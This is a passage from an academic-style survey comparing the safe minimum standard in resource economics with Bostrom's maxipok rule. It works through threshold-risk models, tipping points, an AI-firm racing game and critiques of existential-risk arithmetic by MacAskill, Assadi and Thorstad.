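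The standard can also come close to strict precaution, especially in rich countries. If each listed species cost as much to protect as the condor, the United States could protect them all for around 0.1 percent of its economy, so it could hardly ever claim that the cost of saving one more was intolerable. A poor country with the same species might have to use the exception often. The standard is therefore a real middle position, but how much it differs from strict precaution depends largely on what a country can afford.

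## When expected welfare itself requires the standard

Most defenders of the safe minimum standard justify it by a cautious decision rule or by fairness to future generations, rather than by ordinary welfare maximization. Farmer and Randall argued that no single objective could produce both ordinary economic policy and the standard as an exception to it. In *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* (2004; later version in *Environmental & Resource Economics*, 2008), Margolis and Nævdal showed that a single objective sometimes can. In their model, a planner who cares only about expected welfare may let a resource decline to the edge of the danger zone but no further.

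### Stopping at the edge of risk

Suppose that phosphorus from farms collects in a lake, and 10 percent of the stock disappears naturally each year. Farmers would like to add 10 tonnes a year, which would eventually bring the stock to 100 tonnes. The lake is safe with up to 80 tonnes, but with more than that it may suddenly and permanently turn green with algae. This threshold, like the upper edge of Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone, is where the risk begins, so crossing it does no damage in itself.

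The hazard rate is the chance per year of a catastrophe if one has not happened yet. In this example it is zero up to 80 tonnes and rises steadily above that. After a catastrophe, the country loses a fixed sum every year forever, and the farmers go back to adding 10 tonnes because there is nothing left to protect.

To hold the stock at 80 tonnes, the farmers can add only the 8 tonnes that disappear each year, so they must cut their use by 2 tonnes. The cost of a cut rises with its square. According to Margolis and Nævdal, staying at the threshold is optimal if

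*A* ≥ *c* · *r* · (*r* + δ) · *g*/λ₁ + (*c*/2) · *g*²

*A* is the yearly loss after a catastrophe, *g* is the cut needed to stay at the threshold, and *c* scales the cost of cutting. The discount rate is *r*, and the pollutant decays at rate δ. The slope λ₁ is how much each tonne above the threshold raises the hazard rate.

Let *c* = 1, *r* = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and *g* = 2, with money in millions of dollars. If λ₁ is 0.01, each extra tonne adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe, and the loss must be at least 1.5 + 2 = $3.5 million a year. If λ₁ is 0.001, the loss must be at least 15 + 2 = $17 million a year.

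The condition comes from asking whether to let one more tonne into the lake. With the steeper slope and a loss of $3.5 million, the calculation goes as follows:

- Allowing the tonne saves the farmers $2 million, since the last tonne they cut costs them *c* × *g*.
- The tonne raises the hazard rate by 0.01, but this effect shrinks by 10 percent a year through decay and counts for 5 percent less each year through discounting. Over time it amounts to a chance of 0.01/0.15, or about 6.7 percent.
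- A catastrophe would cost $3.5 million a year but end the $2 million yearly cost of the cuts. The net loss of $1.5 million a year has a present value of $30 million.

A 6.7 percent chance of losing $30 million is an expected loss of $2 million, the same amount the farmers would save. If the loss were any larger, the extra tonne would not be worth the risk.

The discount rate has a large effect on the result:

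| Slope of the hazard rate | Smallest loss at a 5 percent discount rate | Smallest loss at a 2 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $3.5 million a year | $2.5 million a year |
| 0.001 | $17 million a year | $6.8 million a year |

Margolis and Nævdal therefore avoid an explicit appeal to fairness, but anyone who uses their condition still has to decide how much future losses matter.

### What a manager needs to know

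A manager can check the condition using only minimum figures for the loss and the slope. If the loss is at least $20 million a year and the slope is at least 0.001, the condition holds, because a larger loss or a steeper slope only strengthens the case for stopping. Working out the best way to run some risk, by contrast, requires exact figures for both or probabilities for their possible values. Margolis and Nævdal add that if the best policy is probably close to the standard, the research needed to find it may not be worth paying for.

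They describe this as Knightian uncertainty. That seems too generous, because a minimum for the slope is already information about probability, and a manager without one can't use the condition. The manager also needs to know the cost of cuts and how fast the pollutant decays. The condition therefore requires less information than ordinary cost-benefit analysis but more than minimax.

The condition can also be used to calculate when the cost exception applies. If the threshold were at 70 tonnes instead of 80, the farmers would have to cut 3 tonnes a year, at a cost of $4.5 million. With the lower slope, the loss would have to be at least $27 million a year to justify the cut. If the loss were only $17 million, the country should accept some risk, even though protection would cost much less than the catastrophe. Bishop left it to society to decide what cost was intolerable, but here the limit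 follows from the size of the loss, the slope of the hazard rate and the discount rate.

The calculation works only if the loss is finite. As the loss grows without limit, the condition holds for any positive slope, however small, and no cost is too high, so the standard becomes strict precaution.

### When risk starts gradually

If the hazard rate has a slope of zero at the threshold, no finite loss is large enough to justify stopping there, and some risk is always optimal. Suppose the hazard rate rises with the square of the distance above the threshold. Halving a small step above the threshold then halves the farmers' saving but cuts the risk to a quarter. However large the loss, the saving from a small enough step exceeds the expected harm.

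The case for the standard therefore depends on how sharply risk rises past a threshold. Margolis and Nævdal give the example of acid rain, where the risk of mass deaths rises rapidly once the pH falls below 4.5. Laws can also create sharp thresholds. Under the American Clean Air Act, local authorities risk losing control of development policy if the yearly average of certain pollutants exceeds a federal limit. A local official may sensibly treat that limit as a safe minimum standard even if the federal government chose it badly.

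Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can make the expected hazard rate start rising gradually, even if the actual rate rises sharply from the threshold. Margolis and Nævdal suggest starting from the lowest level at which the threshold might lie, recalculating the hazard rate from there and applying the same condition. But suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 90 tonnes, and each tonne above it adds one percentage point to the hazard rate. At 81 tonnes there is a 10 percent chance of being over the threshold, by half a tonne on average, so the expected hazard rate is 0.05 percent. At 82 tonnes it is 0.2 percent. The recalculated hazard rate starts with a slope of zero, so a planner who maximizes expected welfare should go at least slightly past 80 tonnes. Maximizing expected welfare can still require the standard under this kind of uncertainty if the hazard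 rate jumps at the threshold instead of rising from zero.

### Small steps and large ones

Margolis and Nævdal present their condition as sufficient, but they derive it by checking whether a small step above the threshold raises expected welfare. A large step can do so even when a small one doesn't, and they acknowledge in their appendix that the underlying tests are necessary but not sufficient.

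This happens in the lake with the steeper slope and a loss of exactly $3.5 million a year. Staying at 80 tonnes costs $2 million a year, or $40 million in present value. If the farmers cut only 1 tonne instead of 2, they spend $0.5 million a year, but the stock drifts up towards 90 tonnes and the hazard rate rises towards 10 percent a year. If the hazard rate keeps rising in a straight line, the expected cost of this policy, including the catastrophe, is about $39.1 million. Once the lake is likely to be lost soon anyway, additional risk does less harm, so the farmers might as well save money in the meantime.

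The gap is small here. If the loss were $4 million a year, the half-cut would cost about $44 million and staying would be better. But a manager should compare the standard with a few much riskier policies before calling it optimal. The condition is more reliable in the other direction, because if it fails, going slightly over the threshold improves expected welfare.

### Background risk

Background risk is the risk of catastrophe that remains whatever people decide. For example, an endangered population might collapse from disease even if nobody touches its habitat. Margolis and Nævdal add such a risk to their model and report that the condition stays the same. Staying at the threshold then avoids adding to the background risk, though it is no longer strictly safe.

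When perfect safety is impossible, it helps to understand the standard as a refusal to add risk. But the condition changes if the background risk threatens the same resource, because the resource may be lost even if it is protected. A constant background risk acts like an addition to the discount rate. In the lake with the lower slope, a background risk of 1 percent a year raises the smallest loss that justifies stopping from $17 million to about $21 million a year, and a risk of 5 percent raises it to $42 million. Refusing to add risk is therefore easiest to justify when the background risk is low.

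### When nobody can see the threshold

Nævdal (2013), in *Safe Minimum Standard (SMS)*, described the standard as a rule to choose only from non-risky actions. Much of the later research concerns cases where it is hard to tell which actions are non-risky.

A common assumption is that crossing an unknown threshold causes the catastrophe at once, so any level already reached without disaster is safe. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) applies this idea to a resource reserve. The manager runs no risk, and learns nothing new about the threshold, until the reserve falls below its previous minimum.

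In such a model, it can be optimal to keep pollution at its present level. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that one more tonne of pollution crosses the threshold, and the catastrophe would cost $300 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so if the extra tonne is worth only $2 million, society should stop. It has no reason to return to a lower level unless the pollution does harm in other ways, because the present level has proved safe. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel obtained this result in 1994, and *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) proved it under weaker assumptions. Stopping is optimal at a range of pollution levels, so two otherwise identical countries may rightly keep to different standards because they polluted different amounts in the past.

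Liski and Salanié mainly study catastrophes that take time to appear. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can still turn back after the first crack. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the point where catastrophic melting begins, and nobody would know yet.

Suppose a rise in pollution had a 20 percent chance of triggering a catastrophe, which would take 20 years on average to appear, with a constant chance of appearing each year. If none has appeared after 20 years, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8 percent. After 40 years, it is about 3 percent. A rise that happened long ago without a catastrophe since is therefore less worrying than an equal rise last year.

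When past pollution may lead to a catastrophe, the best response depends on whether cutting pollution now would reduce the damage. If cutting would help a lot, Liski and Salanié find that society should cut sharply at first, and may let pollution rise again, even past its former level, once enough time has passed without disaster. If cutting would help little, a higher chance of catastrophe is a reason to pollute more and enjoy the benefits while they last. A fixed limit would be wrong in both cases, although a temporary one could be right in the first.

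*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where people can slow the growth of a harmful stock but can't reduce it. The hazard rate jumps from zero to a fixed level when the stock passes a point nobody can observe. People should be cautious early on, while the stock may still be below that point. As the stock nears the highest level where the point could be, they should become less cautious, because the stock has almost certainly passed it already and further restraint protects very little.

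In *Inertia Risk*, Crépin and Nævdal (2020) let the hazard rate lag behind the physical change that drives it, as it might when a warming climate puts growing stress on an ecosystem. In standard models, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is either zero or one. With a lag, it can be anything in between, so a country that exceeds a limit may still have time to avoid the disaster.

Greater uncertainty does not always justify more caution. Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found that as uncertainty falls, the best amount of precaution can first rise and then fall. According to *A review of tipping points and precaution using HJB equations*, the possibility of a sudden shift always justifies lower production in a standard pollution model. In its models of harvesting and of saving capital, whether that possibility justifies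 more caution depends on how willing people are to shift consumption between years.

### More than one decision-maker

Margolis and Nævdal assume a single planner. When several people use the same resource, each gets the whole benefit of using more but bears only part of the risk. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) reviews research showing that people who share a lake may pollute it past its threshold even when they would all be better off holding back.

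The threat of collapse can also help people who share a resource cooperate. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, considers people who share a groundwater reservoir that salt water will ruin if they draw too much. If they know the limit, and a share of the safe amount is valuable enough, nobody gains by taking more than their share while the others keep to theirs. But if everyone expects the others to drain the reservoir, each has reason to join in. When the limit is unknown, the users may keep to the amount that has proved safe. If that amount isn't valuable enough, they increase their use once, by more than is best for the group, and then keep to the new level if the reservoir survives. They make one increase rather than several small ones because surviving a small increase wouldn't show how close the limit is.

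Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms whose safe level of capability rises at a steady pace as safety research advances. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below that level. If the leading firm exceeds it, both firms face a hazard rate of a disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent. Safety research advances at half the firms' full speed, and the hazard rate is constant above the threshold. If the hazard rate is below 5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to stay at the threshold, because either would earn more by racing. If it is above 10 percent, staying at the threshold is stable and unconditional racing is not. Between 5 and 10 percent, both outcomes are stable. Each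 firm would earn more if both stayed at the threshold, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival will always race. These limits are based only on the firms' lost profits, so the firms may race at a level of risk that would be unacceptable to everyone else.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a more capable system for a year before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival can't erase by racing in response. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators monitor it.

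## How maxipok ranks actions and when the ranking fails

Maximizing expected welfare can lead to a safe minimum standard when risk rises sharply past a threshold. Bostrom argued that it also leads to maxipok when the future is large enough. If humanity could last for millions of centuries, slightly reducing the probability of losing that future can matter more than anything else a donor might achieve.

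### From future lives to a rule

For his most cautious estimate, Bostrom assumed that humanity lives only on Earth, that the planet will stay habitable for another billion years, and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. If each person lives for 100 years, there could be 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives.

Suppose a research project would reduce the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. On average, it would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. A donor who could save a million people for certain would therefore do a hundred times as much good, in expectation, by funding the project instead.

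Maxipok follows if every OK outcome has roughly the same enormous value and every catastrophe has roughly none, because an action's expected value is then its probability of an OK outcome multiplied by a constant. The best action is therefore the one with the highest probability of an OK outcome, and no other comparison is necessary. Maximin can't identify this action, because every action has the same worst case, extinction.

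The derivation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that a life counts equally no matter when it is lived. Bostrom thought that people who reject these assumptions could still have strong reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the human future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. But an appeal to loyalty provides no figure like 100 million lives, so it can't establish that preventing catastrophe outranks other duties. Bostrom accepted that the priority of preventing catastrophe may vary substantially between moral theories.

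### Trading delay against risk

In 2003 Bostrom considered whether similar premises instead imply that people should hurry. He estimated that the stars in our local group of galaxy clusters could support 10²³ people at once. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives, so a utilitarian seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

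He rejected this because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of 10 million years would remove 1 percent of its value, the same as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing it altogether. If safety checks held back a dangerous technology for 50 years but cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the cut would be worth 100,000 years of delay, which is 2,000 times the delay the checks caused.

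This result depends on giving welfare in the distant future its full weight. If a planner discounted welfare at 3 percent a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about four months.

Maxipok also depends on counting people who don't exist yet. For someone who cares only about people now alive, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut their lives short, by an average of 40 years on Bostrom's figures. Delaying new technology could deprive them of even more years if it would have let them live far longer. Bostrom concluded that such a person has to balance speed against safety, whereas a utilitarian who counts future people should always choose safety.

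### What counts as an OK outcome

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, according to whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity. He defines technological maturity as the ability to produce goods and control nature at close to the highest feasible level.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered disease kills everyone |
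| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilization collapses and never recovers |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity but permanently loses most of the value it could have achieved | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A hostile alien civilization attacks |

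"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, so it would not necessarily be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into another species. It would also not be a catastrophe if they died out when the universe could no longer support life, provided they had achieved much of what they could. Bostrom calls that outcome an existential success. In practice he sets subsequent ruination aside, because people today can affect it only by helping humanity reach maturity in good condition.

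Historians could in principle recognize extinction or stagnation without making a moral judgement, but to recognize a flawed realization they would have to decide how much value a good future should contain. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) examines definitions on which an existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She notes that the cut-off is vague, since 90 percent and 50 percent would both be reasonable choices.

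The choice of cut-off can reverse maxipok's ranking. Suppose a policy would remove a 2 percent risk of extinction but would be certain to permanently reduce the future's value by 60 percent. If only losses of at least 90 percent count as existential catastrophes, the result is OK, so a follower of maxipok would adopt the policy even though it lowers expected value from 98 percent of the maximum to 40 percent. They would reject it with a cut-off of 50 percent, because the policy would then itself be an existential catastrophe.

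Greaves also points out that a dictatorship everybody expects to last forever might fall after ten years. If the definition of existential catastrophe depended on what happened later, nobody could tell at the time whether one had occurred. She therefore leans towards a definition based on expected value, which people can at least estimate on the day of the takeover.

### Why not keep the world as it is?

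Because permanent stagnation is a catastrophe, people can't maximize the probability of an OK outcome by stopping where they are. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket would be stable on the launch pad or in space, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. If the crew throttled back to hover, the rocket would stay in one place for longer and then crash. They do better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a safe trajectory rather than a state it could sustain for some time.

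Faster technological progress can also be dangerous, because some technologies could be fatal if people acquired them before they had the wisdom or the institutions to control them. Nuclear weapons require forms of uranium or plutonium that are rare and expensive to make. Bostrom argues that civilization might not have lasted if anyone could have built one from common materials. In 2002 he recommended trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, for example by speeding up work on vaccines and disease sensors while delaying biological weapons.

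Maxipok can also support drastic measures. In the same article he argued that if a country insisted on developing uncontrolled self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion had failed, other states would be justified in using force. But he warned in 2013 that leaders could use speculative dangers as an excuse for aggression or for restricting civil liberties, and that clumsy attempts at prevention could increase existential risk overall.

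These difficulties help explain why Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. He thought altruism was too scarce to waste, and that people tended to direct it to projects that made them feel good. Preventing a future catastrophe brings little of that feeling, because there are no victims yet to help. He meant maxipok to correct this bias. He also pointed out that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, since one catastrophe could prevent a worse one.

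### A safer world with a worse future

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but replied that many actions could affect it without being aimed at existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, express the point as a formula. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the decision-maker simply wastes the time or money available. The action's value is

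(*Px* − *Pb*) · *Kb* + *Px* · (*Kx* − *Kb*)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the value of a catastrophe set to zero. Subtracting the baseline's expected value, *Pb* · *Kb*, from the action's, *Px* · *Kx*, gives the formula. MacAskill and Assadi call the term before the plus sign the action's existential impact and the term after it the trajectory impact. Maxipok ranks actions only by their existential impact.

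In their main example, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times.

| | Probability of avoiding catastrophe | Value of the future if avoided | Expected value |
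|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is a gain of 0.01 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05. Forming the government therefore reduces expected value by 0.04, but a follower of maxipok would form it anyway.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the terrorists would pose the same 1 percent risk in each of the next six centuries, the chance of surviving without a government would be about 94 percent, and the government would be the better choice. But one realistic set of numbers is enough to show that the safest action need not be the best. A permanent loss of 5 percent of humanity's potential is as bad as a 5 percent chance of extinction, even though it doesn't sound like the destruction of that potential.

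Maxipok can also lead people to overlook good opportunities. Suppose a clause requiring nations to renew a treaty on the use of space every 50 years would raise the expected value of the future by 2 percent without affecting existential risk. At a survival probability of 0.99, that is a gain of about 0.02. A programme that cut existential risk by a tenth of a percentage point would gain only 0.001, but a follower of maxipok would choose the programme.

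### Near-best or near-worthless futures

Bostrom said, in a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall almost entirely into two clusters, one near-worthless and one of some specific high value, and no action can move the future outside them. *K* would then be almost the same for every action. A world government could do serious lasting harm only by raising the chance of a near-worthless future, which maxipok already takes into account.

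The clusters would have to be very tight, however. Even in a cluster of futures worth 95 to 100 percent of the maximum, the gap between the worst and the best is five times as large as the gain from removing a 1 percent risk of extinction.

One argument for two clusters is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving, so one that could achieve 1 percent of the possible value might inevitably achieve at least 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi offer an immortal dictator who controls the world as a counterexample. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

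A more economic version of the argument starts from the limits of people's private wants. Suppose everybody spends up to $10 million a year on themselves and gives the rest to moral causes. A person with $10 million would give nothing, but a person with $1 billion would give 99 percent. In a very rich future, even people with weak moral concerns might devote almost all resources to doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants, such as the desire to own more galaxies than one's neighbour, have no natural limit. Moral causes can also be mistaken, and a rich civilization might spend its wealth on endless temples to its god.

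Another argument is that value has an upper limit. Many people would say that a world of a hundred billion people living free, happy lives on a restored Earth is already close to the best possible future. If the limit is 100 and such a world scores 95, a larger civilization can add at most 5. Nearly every civilization that survived and avoided disaster might then end up close to the limit.

MacAskill and Assadi object that the limit on value must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it, but high enough that humanity isn't near it already. They also object that a limit on total value makes today's choices depend on irrelevant facts, such as how happy people were in ancient Egypt or whether there are distant aliens. Finally, while happiness may have a limit, suffering doesn't seem to, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad.

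If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be, even a very small chance of an enormous hell could make humanity's survival bad on balance. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that a chance of more than one in 10²² would be enough, because there are about 10²² star systems within reach that someone could fill with suffering. Promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do, which is the reverse of what maxipok recommends. This is a serious problem for the combination of views, but the argument relies on a tiny probability of a vast loss, and people who distrust such reasoning elsewhere should be wary of it here.

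The best use of resources may also be vastly better than almost any other. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, some physical process might produce far more of it per unit of energy than human lives could. A civilization that spread this process across many star systems would create a near-best future, and any other future would be nearly worthless by comparison.

The evidence on this is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But when a light or a sound gets physically stronger, people usually perceive a much smaller increase, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that many people would give up ten years as good as their best moments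 for a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience. They remain undecided, which seems right.

The critics' strongest objection to maxipok is that different groups may control different parts of the future, and some may use their share well while others don't. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, only the best use of resources has any real value, and groups that pursue it will control 30 percent of what humanity settles. Raising their share to 31 percent would add 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to expected value. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 91 percent would add only 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. The objection is weaker if thousands of groups divide the future in ways that nobody today can influence, because present actions would then barely change the overall share.

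Uncertainty about whether outcomes fall into two clusters also counts against relying on that assumption. Suppose that in the world-government case, the government's harmful effects disappear if the assumption is true, leaving only the gain of 0.01, but the government causes a net loss of 0.04 if the assumption is false. The government is then worth forming only if the assumption has more than an 80 percent chance of being true.

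Another defence of maxipok is that most changes fade. If people overthrew the world government after 200 years, a 5 percent loss over that time would be trivial in a billion-year future, and removing the risk of extinction would be worth far more. MacAskill and Assadi respond that lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction, since advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and groups that settled distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. They add that if only extinction had lasting effects, people should maximize the chance of survival, which is a narrower aim than maxipok. That aim would give no reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, for example.

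### Does one counterexample defeat a rule of thumb?

A defender of maxipok can accept the world-government example and keep the rule, because people judge a rule of thumb by how often it guides them well compared with other rules. A hiker who always turns back when thunder starts will sometimes miss a safe walk, but that doesn't make turning back a bad rule.

We have reasons to expect maxipok to do fairly well. Even if the strict version of the two-cluster assumption is false, a weaker one may be true. Most events that permanently damage the future may destroy nearly all of its value, and would therefore already count as existential catastrophes. Rival governments can also agree to avoid ending the world without agreeing on which values should shape it afterwards.

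An action's effects on *K* are also often impossible to predict. If officials think a world government is equally likely to make later centuries 5 percent better or 5 percent worse, the two possibilities cancel out, leaving only the reduction in risk, and maxipok gives the right answer. It is least reliable when an action reduces risk by permanently restricting what people can do, because the loss is then a foreseeable part of the plan.

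MacAskill and Assadi accept that reducing existential risk remains important but argue against making it the only priority. They suggest that altruists should work on any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. This rule covers more of what matters than maxipok does, but anyone using it must estimate *K* as well as *P*, and people who disagree about values will give very different estimates. It is not yet clear that fallible people would make better choices with the broader rule.

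In *Beyond Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt proposes adding to maxipok rather than replacing it. He argues that avoiding existential risk is necessary but not sufficient for a good long-term future, and that a great future would almost certainly require a good process of reflection to guide it. People can prepare for such a process now, though he warns against committing to any particular version before anyone understands what it requires.

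### When the risk never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges Bostrom's estimate of how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. People who worry about existential risk often think it is high, and Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 percent for this century fairly typical. But if the risk stays that high in every century, humanity probably doesn't have a long future to lose.

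In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Surviving the present century is then worth 1/*r* centuries on average, counting this one. Halving this century's risk has the following effect:

| Risk in each century | Value of surviving this century, in centuries | Reduction in risk | Gain, in centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 10 points | 0.5 |
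| 2% | 50 | 1 point | 0.5 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 0.1 points | 0.5 |

The gain is always half a century, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

In Bostrom's example, a billion people are alive at a time and each lives for 100 years, which makes a billion lives a century. If the risk is a constant 20 percent per century, the model implies that surviving this century is worth 5 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶, so cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives on average instead of 100 million. With a constant risk of 0.1 percent, the same cut saves 10,000. Those are still good results for a cheap project, but they no longer outweigh everything else a donor could do.

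High constant risk also makes maxipok harder to apply. If the risk is 20 percent a century, the chance of surviving even a hundred centuries is about one in 5 billion. The probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the long run would be almost zero whatever people did, so maxipok would give little help in choosing between policies. Another few centuries of good lives would still be well worth having.

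Thorstad tests several changes to the model. If each century is better than the last, preventing extinction becomes more valuable, but high risk still limits the gain. For example, if a century's value grows with the square of its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20 percent, but almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2 percent. In the simple model, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in all centuries at once is still worth only five-ninths of the present century.

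Bostrom's conclusion can survive if humanity is passing through a short period of danger, after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 percent during the dangerous period:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
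|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain is large only if the danger ends soon and very little risk remains afterwards. Bostrom gave reasons to expect this once humanity reaches technological maturity. No disaster on a single planet could then kill everyone, fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and people would have much better advice on avoiding the remaining dangers.

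Thorstad is not convinced. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid but probably not from an engineered disease or a hostile AI. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. He adds that governments tend to spend too little on safety that benefits the whole world.

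Thorstad's paper leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the remaining risks. In the discussion of a summary by Riley Harris, one reader objected that this possibility is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another thought it reasonable to treat such a large question separately. Because of this omission, Thorstad has shown what Bostrom's argument needs but hasn't shown that it fails.

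Another reply is that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance of ever reducing existential risk to nearly zero. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will stay at 20 percent a century for two centuries and then fall to 0.01 percent a century, and a 99 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay high.

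The constant risk might also be lower than it seems. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year that the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used in 2006. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at a tenth of that rate it would last 10,000. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018 percent a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The longer futures therefore count for more when we average over uncertain risks, though 5,500 years is still far short of a billion.

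### Tiny chances of vast value

The reply based on a 1 percent chance becomes stronger as the possible future gets longer. If the risk fell to one in a billion per century after the dangerous period, that 1 percent chance would make the same cut worth about 160,000 centuries. But nearly all of that value would come from a possibility that is probably false.

Bostrom's larger estimates have this problem in an extreme form. He calculated that there could be 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if future minds run on computers spread across the reachable universe. Even a 1 percent chance that this figure is right adds 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of 10 billion on his own assumptions.

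By this reasoning, a government should close every hospital if the money would buy a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in existential risk. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of something vast. The best-known example is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, and doubles with every extra toss. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that utilitarians had not resolved how to treat infinite values and extremely small chances.

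A limit on how valuable a future can be would solve the problem. If no future could be worth more than a trillion lives, a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk would be worth far less than one life. But MacAskill and Assadi criticized this kind of limit, and it would also weaken the original derivation, because the project that cut risk by 10⁻⁸ would save the equivalent of at most 10,000 lives.

A more practical reply is that the probabilities need not be tiny. If existential risk this century is 10 percent or more, a large international effort might reduce it by one percentage point. A million donors would achieve this together if each reduced the risk by 10⁻⁸. Each donor's effect would be small, like one person's contribution to a flood barrier, but few people would call it fanatical to help build one.

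This reply works for a donor who pays for part of a promising project. It doesn't help somebody whose whole project has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success. Nobody can estimate an effect that small well enough to know whether it is positive or negative, which is also a problem for such a person. A conference on asteroid deflection might lead to a better defence or give somebody an idea for a weapon. Bostrom made a similar point about ordinary charity, arguing that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk by enough to outweigh the direct benefit, but that the change could be in either direction. To use maxipok, people need some evidence of which action is safer, and for most everyday choices they don't have any.

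## The two rules applied to the same choices

We can compare the safe minimum standard, maxipok and cost-benefit analysis by applying all three to an invented choice with exact probabilities. No published work appears to compare the safe minimum standard directly with maxipok.

### The rules as formulas

Suppose each option *a* has a cost *c*(*a*) and leaves a probability *p*(*a*) of existential catastrophe.

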